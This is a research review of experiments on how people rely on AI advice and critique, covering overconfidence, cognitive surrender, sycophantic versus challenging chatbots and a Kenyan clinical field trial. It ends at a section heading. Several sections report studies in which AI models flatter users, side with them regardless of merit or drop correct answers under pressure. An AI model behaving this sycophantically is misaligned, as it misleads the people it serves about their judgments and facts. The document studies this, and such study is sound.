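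### Giving up "I don't know"

The students could compare each suggestion with a draft they had just written, but people who ask an AI a factual question often have nothing to compare the answer with. The sensible response may then be to admit that they don't know. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know. The AI, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

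In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. When they could ask the AI, they declined only 6% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| | Declined to answer: without AI → with AI | Answered correctly: without AI → with AI |
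|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no pay for accuracy | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Advice on request, with pay | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Repeat with reminders, no pay | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Repeat with reminders, with pay | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, no pay | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Advice shown automatically, with pay | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Pay made people with AI more accurate, probably because they asked for its advice slightly less often and overruled it more. But they still declined to answer far fewer questions than people without AI. Under this payment scheme, answering was worthwhile only for someone more than 50% sure. In the last experiment, the published rates imply that a paid participant would lose about 4 cents over the six questions without AI and about 39 cents with it.

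Access to the AI led people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have left blank. When people were not paid, it also reduced the number of right answers they gave by about two-thirds.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know it was usually wrong, and many had probably used assistants that answer questions about films correctly. When the researchers tried the same questions on GPT-5.5 and two other recent models, all three got the hardest question wrong but were often right on the rest. Someone who expected that level of accuracy had a good reason to answer. None of the experiments varied how often the AI was right, so they can't show whether people would stop saying "I don't know" as readily with a reliable AI, or whether doing so would be a mistake.

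### Advisers that keep being wrong

If people follow an AI because they have reason to think it reliable, they should stop once it proves unreliable. Jones and colleagues tested this by giving each participant five conversations with the same adviser. The first four showed participants how reliable it was, and in the last it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often the chatbot persuaded participants in the two experiments where they were unsure about the last question.

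| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Participants learned the right answers | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Participants' trust in the chatbots was high from the first conversation. As in the team's experiment described earlier, they learned to distrust a bad adviser only if they got feedback showing its mistakes. Even then, most still followed one that had been wrong all four times.

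People who got no feedback had some ability to detect bad arguments. In the first conversations of both experiments, before the chatbot had a track record, it persuaded people 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. Participants without feedback also guessed that the always-wrong chatbot had made more incorrect statements than the always-right one, but they didn't discount its later advice as a result. Participants who got feedback knew that the always-wrong chatbot was often wrong, but couldn't tell whether it was mistaken or had instructions to mislead them.

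Some wrong positions are hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9. GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5 in some conversations, and it conceded in 54% of them. Participants can check this claim by working back one day, whereas few people can check a claim about air pressure or friction so easily.

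#### Human and AI advisers

Jones and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the human in 65%. These figures include conversations in which the adviser supported the participant's original answer. When the adviser disagreed with that answer in the first conversation, the AI persuaded the participant 83% of the time, while the human did so 50% of the time.

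This comparison provides little evidence about trust in persistently wrong advisers, because every adviser in it had been right either all the time or half the time. The human advisers also weren't experts. They wrote messages about a quarter as long as the AI's, and in 9% of conversations they didn't argue for their assigned position. Even when that position was true, they made false statements to support it 35% of the time.

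In the last conversation, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. The AI's figures were 78% and 63%. The AI's smaller gap suggests that people find it harder to notice when an AI is defending something false than when a human is, although the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. A good record made only the AI more persuasive. After arguing for the truth in four conversations, it persuaded 90% of people on the last question, where it was wrong about half the time.

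### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it cognitive surrender when someone adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and careful thought. This is nearly the same as outsourced judgment. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands a specific task to a tool but keeps control of the problem. The bakery owner offloads if she has a chatbot add up her costs, and surrenders if she asks whether to open the shop and does what it recommends. A student with a calculator still has to work out which sum to do, and *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the distinction to explain why generative AI reduces what students remember in a way that calculators and spreadsheets did not.

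Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, based on a test whose questions tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions determined whether it answered each question correctly. These participants consulted it on more than half of the questions.

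In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 25 points more accurate than a group without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. This pattern persisted under time pressure in the second experiment, and with payment and feedback after each question in the third. Using the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

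People's accuracy depended heavily on the AI's accuracy, but these results do not show that people had stopped thinking. Someone who reads a faulty explanation closely and finds it convincing gives the same wrong answer as someone who copies it. Wrong answers were more common among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less and scored lower on a test of reasoning ability. These people may have scrutinised the chatbot's answers less, or tried just as hard and missed the errors.

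Surrender can also raise accuracy on average. If the effects from the first experiment stayed the same, access to a chatbot that was right a fraction q of the time would change accuracy by 25q − 15(1 − q) points. This is positive when q is above 37.5%, and current models do much better than that on puzzles like these. But people who depend on the AI can't catch its mistakes.

### Warnings, highlights and missing answers

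Designers have tried to prevent this dependence by changing how the advice looks. Bo and colleagues compared three such changes in a 400-person experiment and found that they mostly made people rely less on advice, whether it was right or wrong. One task used two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test, and participants had an equal chance of getting right or wrong advice from GPT-4o. The table covers only cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, so the advice worked much like an objection.

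| Version of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Resisted it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

Only the disclaimer, a sentence reminding people to verify the information, seemed to improve both figures. With plain advice, people were 1.17 times as likely to follow good advice as bad, and the disclaimer raised this ratio to 1.62 (p = 0.04). The researchers tested several measures on two tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, so this result may be due to chance. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, nearly a third of the students who didn't have to give reasons accepted every suggestion despite a similar warning.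 Bo and colleagues caution that an unchanging message may lose its effect over time.

Leaving out the answer had a larger effect on the jar task, where people then had to finish the AI's calculation to find out what number it supported. The share who resisted bad advice completely rose from 15% to 43%, but the share who moved towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%. Some people may have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

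On the logic questions, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 46.1% across all the versions, even though half of the advice was wrong. If people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's, it would have reached 62.1%, so they got less than two-fifths of the possible gain.

Unlike the writing exercise, none of the three changes asked people to evaluate the advice. This might explain why the exercise worked better, although students judging suggestions on their own drafts also had more information to judge with than people facing two difficult logic puzzles.

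### When confidence rises faster than accuracy

AI can make people more accurate while making them worse at judging their own accuracy. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) had people answer yes-or-no reasoning questions and estimate the chance that each answer was right. Without AI, people were right 66% of the time and expected to be right 70% of the time, so they were overconfident by only about 4 points. In a second experiment, people answered and then had a chance to revise. Before revising, one group saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, another saw both the answer and the model's confidence in it, and a control group saw neither.

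Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by about 6 or 7 points compared with the control group, but raised their confidence by more. Overconfidence at least doubled, increasing by 4.2 points when people saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. The models were far more overconfident than the people, and displaying the models' confidence mostly passed that overconfidence on to people without significantly improving their accuracy.

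Nearly all of this happened when people had been unsure of their first answer. When shown the model's confidence, they became 11.9 points more accurate and 14.1 points more overconfident. People who had been fairly sure did not change on either measure. Results were worst when the person was unsure and the model was less confident. When the model's stated confidence was between 80% and 90%, unsure people became more overconfident but no more accurate.

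Overconfidence matters most when someone has to decide how much to stake on an answer. A bakery owner may get a slightly better sales forecast from a chatbot and still lose money, because she is so sure of it that she borrows too much. Sun and colleagues use a simple economic model to show that the loss from overconfidence can outweigh the benefit of being right more often.

In the film experiments, the AI made people less accurate but raised their average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, or from 38 to 74 when money was at stake.

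These findings are about advice in general, and objections may have different effects. Someone who keeps her answer after reading a good argument against it ought to be less confident than before. Sun and colleagues combined cases where the AI agreed with the person and cases where it disagreed, so their averages don't show whether disagreement alone raises or lowers overconfidence.

#### Plans with a missing step

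Advice can also be wrong because it leaves something out. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat. They had ChatGPT write advice for each event, then deleted an important step from it. In one experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see this advice. In another, the researchers assigned 300 people at random to see it or not.

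People who saw the advice became more confident in the AI and in their own planning. Assignment was random, so the advice must have caused both increases. People who used the advice more also wrote more detailed plans, but they tended to miss the deleted step. This pattern is only a correlation, and people who rely on advice may be less thorough planners anyway.

A list of objections could mislead in the same way. If a chatbot finds four weaknesses in a bakery owner's plan to open a second shop and she fixes all four, she may feel that someone has checked the plan, even if the worst problem wasn't on the list.

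### Better answers without better judgment

People might become less dependent on AI critique if it taught them to find the errors themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) looked for this learning over four weeks. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and judged new items without help.

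The conversations immediately raised accuracy by 21 points on average. People changed their minds in 81% of the conversations that began with a wrong judgment, and kept their answer in 99% of those that began with a right one. The researchers had removed items that the chatbot misclassified beforehand, so it almost always argued for the truth. The low rate of switching from right to wrong answers therefore doesn't show that people could resist bad arguments.

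The benefit did not carry over to new items. At the end of each session, people judged items alone, and their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The whole decline came from fake items, which people increasingly took for real. Accuracy also fell by 6.8 points on the items people judged at the start of each session, before any contact with the chatbot, but this change could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7).

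The study provides better evidence that people didn't learn than that AI made them worse. If the conversations had taught a useful skill, accuracy at the start of the later sessions should have risen, but the upper end of the confidence interval is an improvement of less than two points. The study had no comparison group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so any decline may have come from boredom or from tiredness by the end of each session. Only 67 of the 105 people who started were in the final analysis, and each judged just a few items at a time.

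Chatbots might work better if they asked guiding questions. In the transcripts, participants whose chatbot did this tended to do better on fake items before getting help, while those whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to do worse. However, Rani and colleagues examined 21 such features, and the chatbot may have behaved differently with people who were already good at the task, so testing this would require assigning the two styles at random.

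### When a fallible critic does net harm

The accuracy formula is easier to apply to a fallible critic if we count objections instead of decisions. Let p be the share of objections that are sound, meaning that the decision they challenge is wrong. With the correction rate c and the harmful switch rate h measured only on the decisions it objects to, the critic does net harm when:

p < h / (c + h)

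The table applies this to several experiments. For the students, c and h are the acceptance rates for sound and flawed suggestions. For the chatbot conversations, Jones and colleagues estimated c and h for people with different levels of confidence in their first answer.

| | c | h | Share of objections that must be sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students deciding one by one | 81% | 65% | 45% |
| Students who also wrote reasons | 86% | 41% | 32% |
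| Chatbot conversations, people 50% confident | 83% | 82% | 50% |
| Chatbot conversations, people 90% confident | 77% | 60% | 44% |

People with little confidence in their answer were persuaded by good and bad arguments almost equally often, so a critic would have to be right half the time to avoid leaving them worse off. With more confident people, the critic could be right slightly less often, because they were better at keeping right answers.

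These thresholds assume that a bad change hurts as much as a good one helps. In a research proposal, an invented reference could easily do three times as much harm as a sound suggestion does good. The share of sound suggestions needed would then rise to 71% for students deciding one by one and to 59% for those who wrote reasons.

As before, the risk is greater for people who are usually right. The honest critic from the earlier example objects to 95% of bad plans and 40% of good ones. Suppose it reviews 200 plans by a planner who responds like the 90% confident people in the table. If 140 of her plans are good, the critic makes 57 sound objections and 56 mistaken ones, and she fixes about 44 bad plans and spoils about 34 good ones. If 160 are good, it makes 38 sound objections and 64 mistaken ones, and she fixes about 29 bad plans and spoils about 38 good ones, so she would have been better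 off without it.

The better planner could look for a critic that objects to fewer than about 30% of good plans, or get better at rejecting mistaken objections. If writing down her reasons gave her the same rates as the students who wrote down theirs, the original critic would help her again, because she would fix about 33 bad plans and spoil about 26 good ones.

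## Comparisons of agreeing and challenging AI, and which one people choose

The benefit of an AI critique depends on what the person would have used instead. Suppose a planner makes the right decision 80% of the time on her own and 84% of the time after reading a critique. The critique improves her accuracy by 4 points compared with deciding alone. The improvement is only 1 point if she would otherwise have used an impartial chatbot that brought her to 83%, and 8 points if she would have used a chatbot that praised every plan and brought her down to 76%.

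For many people, the alternative to a challenging AI is probably closer to a chatbot that praises them. Ordinary assistants are often sycophantic, meaning they affirm the user's view whether or not it has merit. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. Strangers on a forum may be a harsh standard, though. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter about the study, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the right human comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play, such as adviser or editor.

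### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

People who weigh evidence correctly can still be misled if an AI picks the evidence to fit what they already think. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a person who follows Bayes' rule and tells a chatbot her current guess. The chatbot gives her a true example that fits the guess, and she assumes it would have given the same example whatever her guess.

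A game might have a hidden rule that determines which sets of three numbers are allowed. A player sees 2-4-6 and thinks two rules are equally likely, "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers". The second is correct. If the game uses only even numbers from 2 to 20, in any order and with repeats, the first rule allows 8 sets and the second allows 1,000.

The player guesses "go up by two", and the AI shows her 8-10-12. She treats this as a random pick from the allowed sets, which would have a probability of 1/8 under the narrow rule and 1/1,000 under the broad rule. The likelihood ratio is then 125, and she goes from 50% to 99% sure of the narrow rule, which is wrong. But the AI picked the set to fit her guess and would have done so under either rule, so the correct ratio is 1 and she should have stayed at 50%. An AI that picked an allowed set at random would have shown her a set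 that breaks the narrow rule, such as 14-4-10, more than 99% of the time, and she could have ruled out the narrow rule immediately.

Suppose 100 players start out equally undecided, and 50 guess each rule. Those who guess the narrow rule see sets that go up by two and become nearly certain of it. Those who guess the broad rule, which is correct, see random even numbers, and nearly all of them become certain of it. Half the players are right both before and after using the AI, but afterwards almost everyone is sure.

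Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any number of rules, as long as people guess each rule in proportion to how strongly they believe it. The proof starts from Bayes' rule:

Belief in a rule after an example = belief before × chance of the example under that rule ÷ overall chance of the example

The overall chance of an example is its average chance across all the rules, weighted by how strongly people believe each rule. When the AI fits its examples to people's guesses, each example appears with exactly this chance. Averaging over the examples multiplies by this chance and Bayes' rule divides by it, so the two cancel and leave only the original belief.

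The AI in this analysis never says anything false, so checking its facts would not help. The player is mistaken about how the AI chose its examples. She could avoid this mistake by asking for examples before revealing her guess, so that the AI can't choose them to fit that guess.

#### The rule-guessing experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who played a version of the game in which the rule was "all three numbers must be even". Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In each of the next two rounds, GPT-5.1 showed them three new numbers, and they guessed the rule and rated their confidence again.

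| How the AI chose the new sets | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sets that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Sets that confirmed the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, the AI had instructions to validate people enthusiastically but could choose the sets itself, and 11.8% found the rule.

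The clearest result is that random numbers helped far more than the ordinary chatbot did (p < 0.001). Dropout was uneven, since 16% of the people who saw random numbers gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming sets. Even if none of that 16% had found the rule, the success rate with random numbers would still be about 25%.

Batista and Griffiths also describe the ordinary chatbot as equivalent to the confirming one. Their equivalence test is weak because it allowed a difference in success rates of up to 11.9 percentage points, which is twice the ordinary chatbot's own success rate.

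The evidence that contradiction helps is weaker. People who saw contradicting sets became much less confident, which was appropriate because most of them were wrong, but they did not find the rule significantly more often than people who saw confirming sets (p = 0.14). They also did worse than people who saw random numbers, and this difference is probably not due to chance (p ≈ 0.01 in a simple test). Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 2-8-14 may just switch to "goes up by six". A contradiction rules out the current guess, whereas a random set tends to rule out many wrong guesses at once, including ones the person hasn't thought of yet.

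### Judgments of personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues studied arguments between people, which, unlike a number game, have emotional stakes and no right answer. Their 2025 preprint reported two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people, and the version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum where commenters had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale differed between participants who got affirming replies and those who got non-affirming ones.

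| Affirming minus non-affirming | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of letters after non-affirming replies and 50% after affirming ones. A warm, chatty style made no detectable difference to these judgments. Telling people that a human had written the reply made no detectable difference either, although they rated the advice more highly.

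In the live chat, the comparison AI was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared an AI that always approved with one that always condemned. Either could have produced the difference between the groups, so that difference does not measure the effect of agreement alone. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version. They found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

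For the imagined conflicts, the condemning reply arguably improved people's judgment, since it matched the forum's verdict. Nobody knew who was right in the real conflicts. The condemning AI argued against participants regardless, and some may have apologised for things that weren't their fault.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, made a more informative comparison, between an agreeing AI and a neutral one, in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked with the agreeing AI did not blame the other person more than those who had talked with the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but the result suggests that some of the gap they found came from the condemnation.

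### Three weeks with an agreeing, neutral or challenging AI

In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to an agreeing AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI, and followed them for three weeks. People with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, choosing from 16 topics. The researchers had picked situations in which the person was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that automatic approval could do some harm.

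All three versions ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone and format:

- The agreeing AI had instructions to affirm the user's views and reasoning.
- The neutral AI wrote a reply without any instructions on whether to agree, and a second step then removed any validating language.
- The challenging AI had the neutral version's instructions plus a hidden message, apparently from the user, asking it to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning.

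A second step was needed, which shows how hard it is to get a neutral reply from a model that tends to agree. After each conversation, participants rated it and said how certain they were of their own view.

| With the agreeing AI, people | Compared with neutral | Compared with challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understood by the AI | more | more |
| Found the conversation helpful | more | more |
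| Intended to act on the AI's advice | more | more |
| Felt certain of their own perspective | no significant difference | more |

People who talked with the challenging AI were less certain than those who talked with the agreeing one, but they also felt less understood, found the conversations less helpful and were less inclined to follow the advice. Their lower certainty was an improvement only if they had been too sure to begin with, which the study could not measure. Their weaker intention to act is also ambiguous because the advice differed, with the agreeing AI's being more self-focused than the others'. Ignoring an AI is sensible when it approves of neglecting sleep, but not when it points out the risks.

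Three weeks of using an agreeing AI did not make people less intellectually humble, meaning less willing to accept that they might be wrong. They differed from the neutral group by only 0.01 standard deviations (p = 0.86). They also did not rate themselves significantly more favourably compared with the average person.

The effects that did appear were on relationships. People with the agreeing AI were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others. They also came closer to preferring the AI over friends and family for personal advice. People felt increasingly understood by the AI over the three weeks, even though it didn't remember earlier conversations.

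About 16% of people with an AI did not complete all 12 sessions, but dropout did not differ significantly between conditions. The bigger limitation is that Ibrahim and colleagues compared the neutral and challenging AIs only with the agreeing AI, not with each other. So although only the challenging AI differed significantly from the agreeing AI in certainty, this does not establish that it differed from the neutral AI.

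### Whether agreement harms, neutrality is enough or challenge helps

An AI that agrees with people may make their judgment worse. If so, a neutral AI might remove the harm, and an AI that challenges people might do better still. Each of these claims needs a different comparison to test it.

#### Agreement against no advice

To show that agreement does harm, researchers need a control group that gets no advice. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) included one in three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans were split into four groups. Three discussed gun control with an agreeing chatbot, a disagreeable one or ordinary GPT-4o, while the control group chatted about cats and dogs.

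Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and more certain by 4.04. The disagreeable one made them less extreme by 2.28 points, and ordinary GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity. In a later experiment, agreeing and disagreeable chatbots had different effects on extremity only when they supplied facts. This fits the rational analysis, in which selected true examples mislead people without any flattery. However, a more extreme view on gun control isn't necessarily less accurate.

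Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, also measured accuracy. Their 1,500 participants each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, including stock market forecasts and choices about sharing money. For each decision, people said which way they were leaning. Then they either chatted with an ordinary AI or one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat.

The ordinary AI gave about five arguments for people's initial leanings for every three against. It still moved people away from those leanings. Compared with no chat, it reduced the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts asked to predict the effect on this gap, 82% had expected it to grow. On tasks with a right answer, the AI improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

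This is probably because people already knew some of the arguments for their own side, so they learned more from the three against it than from the five in favour. The more sycophantic version gave a more lopsided selection of arguments and moderated people's views less, but it didn't push their views significantly further apart than having no chat did.

Agreement can do harm, but a mildly agreeable AI can still be better than no AI. In the rule-guessing game, however, the ordinary chatbot mostly gave examples that fitted people's guesses, which did little to correct them. The harm probably depends less on how friendly an AI is than on whether it also gives people information that conflicts with their view.

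#### Neutral information and active challenge

The best evidence for neutrality is the success of random numbers in the rule-guessing game. In the three-week study, replacing agreement with neutrality changed how people felt about the AI and their relationships but made no detectable difference to their certainty or humility. That study didn't measure whether people made better decisions, so it can't show that neutrality is enough.

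The claim that actively challenging people helps more than staying neutral has the least support. Contradiction did worse than neutral evidence in the game. Rathje and colleagues found that a disagreeable chatbot made attitudes more moderate, but they did not show that it made them more accurate. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group for comparison.

A more selective kind of challenge has done better, at least when compared with agreement. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students with little experience of machine learning tried to fix two models, each with four planted errors, using a different chatbot for each model. Both chatbots got a list of the student's misconceptions from another AI model, which had seen the solutions. One chatbot endorsed the misconceptions and the other corrected them. When students had no misconceptions, the two were meant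 to behave alike.

The correcting chatbot acted much like an honest critic. Students gave up more of their mistaken beliefs, followed bad advice less often and ended up with significantly better models when they used it than when they used the agreeing chatbot. However, the correcting chatbot had an answer key, which a chatbot reviewing a business plan doesn't have. The study also had no neutral chatbot, so it can't show whether students needed the corrections or would have done as well with an AI that only explained the common causes of poor results.

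### Which AI people choose

An AI's criticism can't help people who stop talking to it. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people describe a personal situation and exchange three messages with each of three AIs, one agreeing, one neutral and one challenging. The AIs were unlabeled and came in random order. Participants then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to.

Most people (54.6%) chose the agreeing AI. The published test statistic implies that 20% to 25% chose the challenging one. People who chose the agreeing AI were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice. The two groups were about equally likely to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

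Most people's reason for choosing agreement was therefore not that they thought the advice was better. Some may only have wanted comfort, which can be a good reason when the problem is personal. People might choose differently for a tax return or a loan application. The experiment also measured preference after three messages, before anyone could learn how the advice turned out.

People don't seem to want unlimited agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary AI was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models. Those models showed no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. Existing assistants may already be about as agreeable as users like.

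An AI that challenges people also risks seeming biased. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the agreeing chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased, although both were equally one-sided. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat study, participants described the agreeing AI as objective or fair about as often as the condemning one. So people who choose a challenging AI for its objectivity and people who choose an agreeing one may both believe they are getting an impartial opinion.

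### Whether people can tell when agreement serves them worse

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared how reliable an assistant was with how much people liked it. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one version was mildly sycophantic, another was strongly sycophantic, and the ordinary version had no special instructions.

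All four versions answered 53% to 54% of general knowledge questions correctly. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer on another set of questions, the objective version finished with 81.9% right, the ordinary one with 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one with 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each use one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. Participants rated the objective version lower on respect and satisfaction than any of the others. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. The groups challenged by Chiang and colleagues' interactive critic also gave lower ratings, but they were rating their own performance.

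Naveed and Fain point out that their study doesn't show that people prefer an assistant that gives them wrong answers, because they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The participants discussed policy questions, where nobody could score the assistant as right or wrong, and never saw the sycophantic versions abandon a correct answer. They may have disliked the objective version's manner more than its independence.

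The objective version had no detectable benefit on the one task where the researchers could measure one. A further 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the assistants and revised them. An AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5. Scores rose by 0.34 points with the objective version and 0.29 with the ordinary one. Final quality did not differ significantly between any of the four assistants, so choosing the friendlier one did not measurably lower the quality of an email.

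People became less confident in 13.9% of their discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% of those with the ordinary version. However, the overall difference in confidence across the four versions was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). Opinions changed in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions.

Bo and colleagues' study is a better test of whether people notice when an agreeing chatbot harms their performance, because the same students used both chatbots and did measurably worse with the agreeing one. In interviews, 71% said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots, and the students rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. With only 24 students, the study could have missed a moderate difference in ratings, but the interviews suggest that most students didn't realize they had done worse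 with one chatbot.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) seems to contradict this. When researchers asked people to rate chatbots on traits such as uncritical agreement and obsequiousness, people scored the highly sycophantic ones more than two standard deviations higher. But participants knew from the questions what to look for, and the conversations were about personal and moral matters, where people may find excessive praise easier to recognise. Bo and colleagues designed their chatbots to differ in agreement but not in flattery.

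People can probably recognise flattery more easily than agreement with a mistake. If a student wrongly believes she has found the fault in a model, a chatbot that agrees with her sounds knowledgeable. To notice the mistake, she would need to know the right answer already, or run the model after making her fix and see that it still performs badly.

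## Field trials of AI that checks professionals' work

Most participants in the experiments so far had little at stake. Clinicians and scientific reviewers, by contrast, usually know the task well, are responsible for the result and have other work waiting. Their expertise should make it easier to recognise a bad objection, but it also leaves fewer errors for the AI to catch, and when they are busy, considering each objection takes time they need for other work. Professionals also use the same AI critic day after day, so they can learn what it tends to catch or get used to dismissing its objections. Field trials also allow researchers to follow what happens to the patient or the paper afterwards.

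Two large randomized field trials have tested AI critique of professionals' work. In Kenya, an AI checked clinicians' notes during patient visits. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, an AI commented on reviewers' reports.

### An AI that reads the notes during the visit

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and treat everything from coughs to chest pain. In February 2024, Penda gave them an AI tool called AI Consult. Clinicians had to click a button, choose which part of the visit to get feedback on and read the reply. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that they used it in only about 60% of visits. Asking for feedback interrupted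 the visit. It also depended on the clinician suspecting a problem, so clinicians who were confident in a wrong decision had no reason to ask.

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs without a request. When a clinician finishes typing in a field such as symptoms, diagnosis or medicines and moves to the next one, the record system sends the notes to GPT-4o. A reply comes back in about three seconds, in one of three forms:

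- A green tick means that the AI found no problem.
- A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- A red pop-up means a serious concern. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert about his raised heart rate and suggested checking his heart. Njeri heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

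AI Consult is close to an honest critic, because it is meant to flag a problem only when it finds one. Independent doctors found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red diagnosis rating, 35% of those that ended with yellow and 21% of those that ended with green. The ratings for the choice of tests were uninformative, though, with error rates of 29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green.

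The timing of the objection also mattered. Penda first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take back. Checking after each field let them change their minds before they told the patient the plan.

### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the notes

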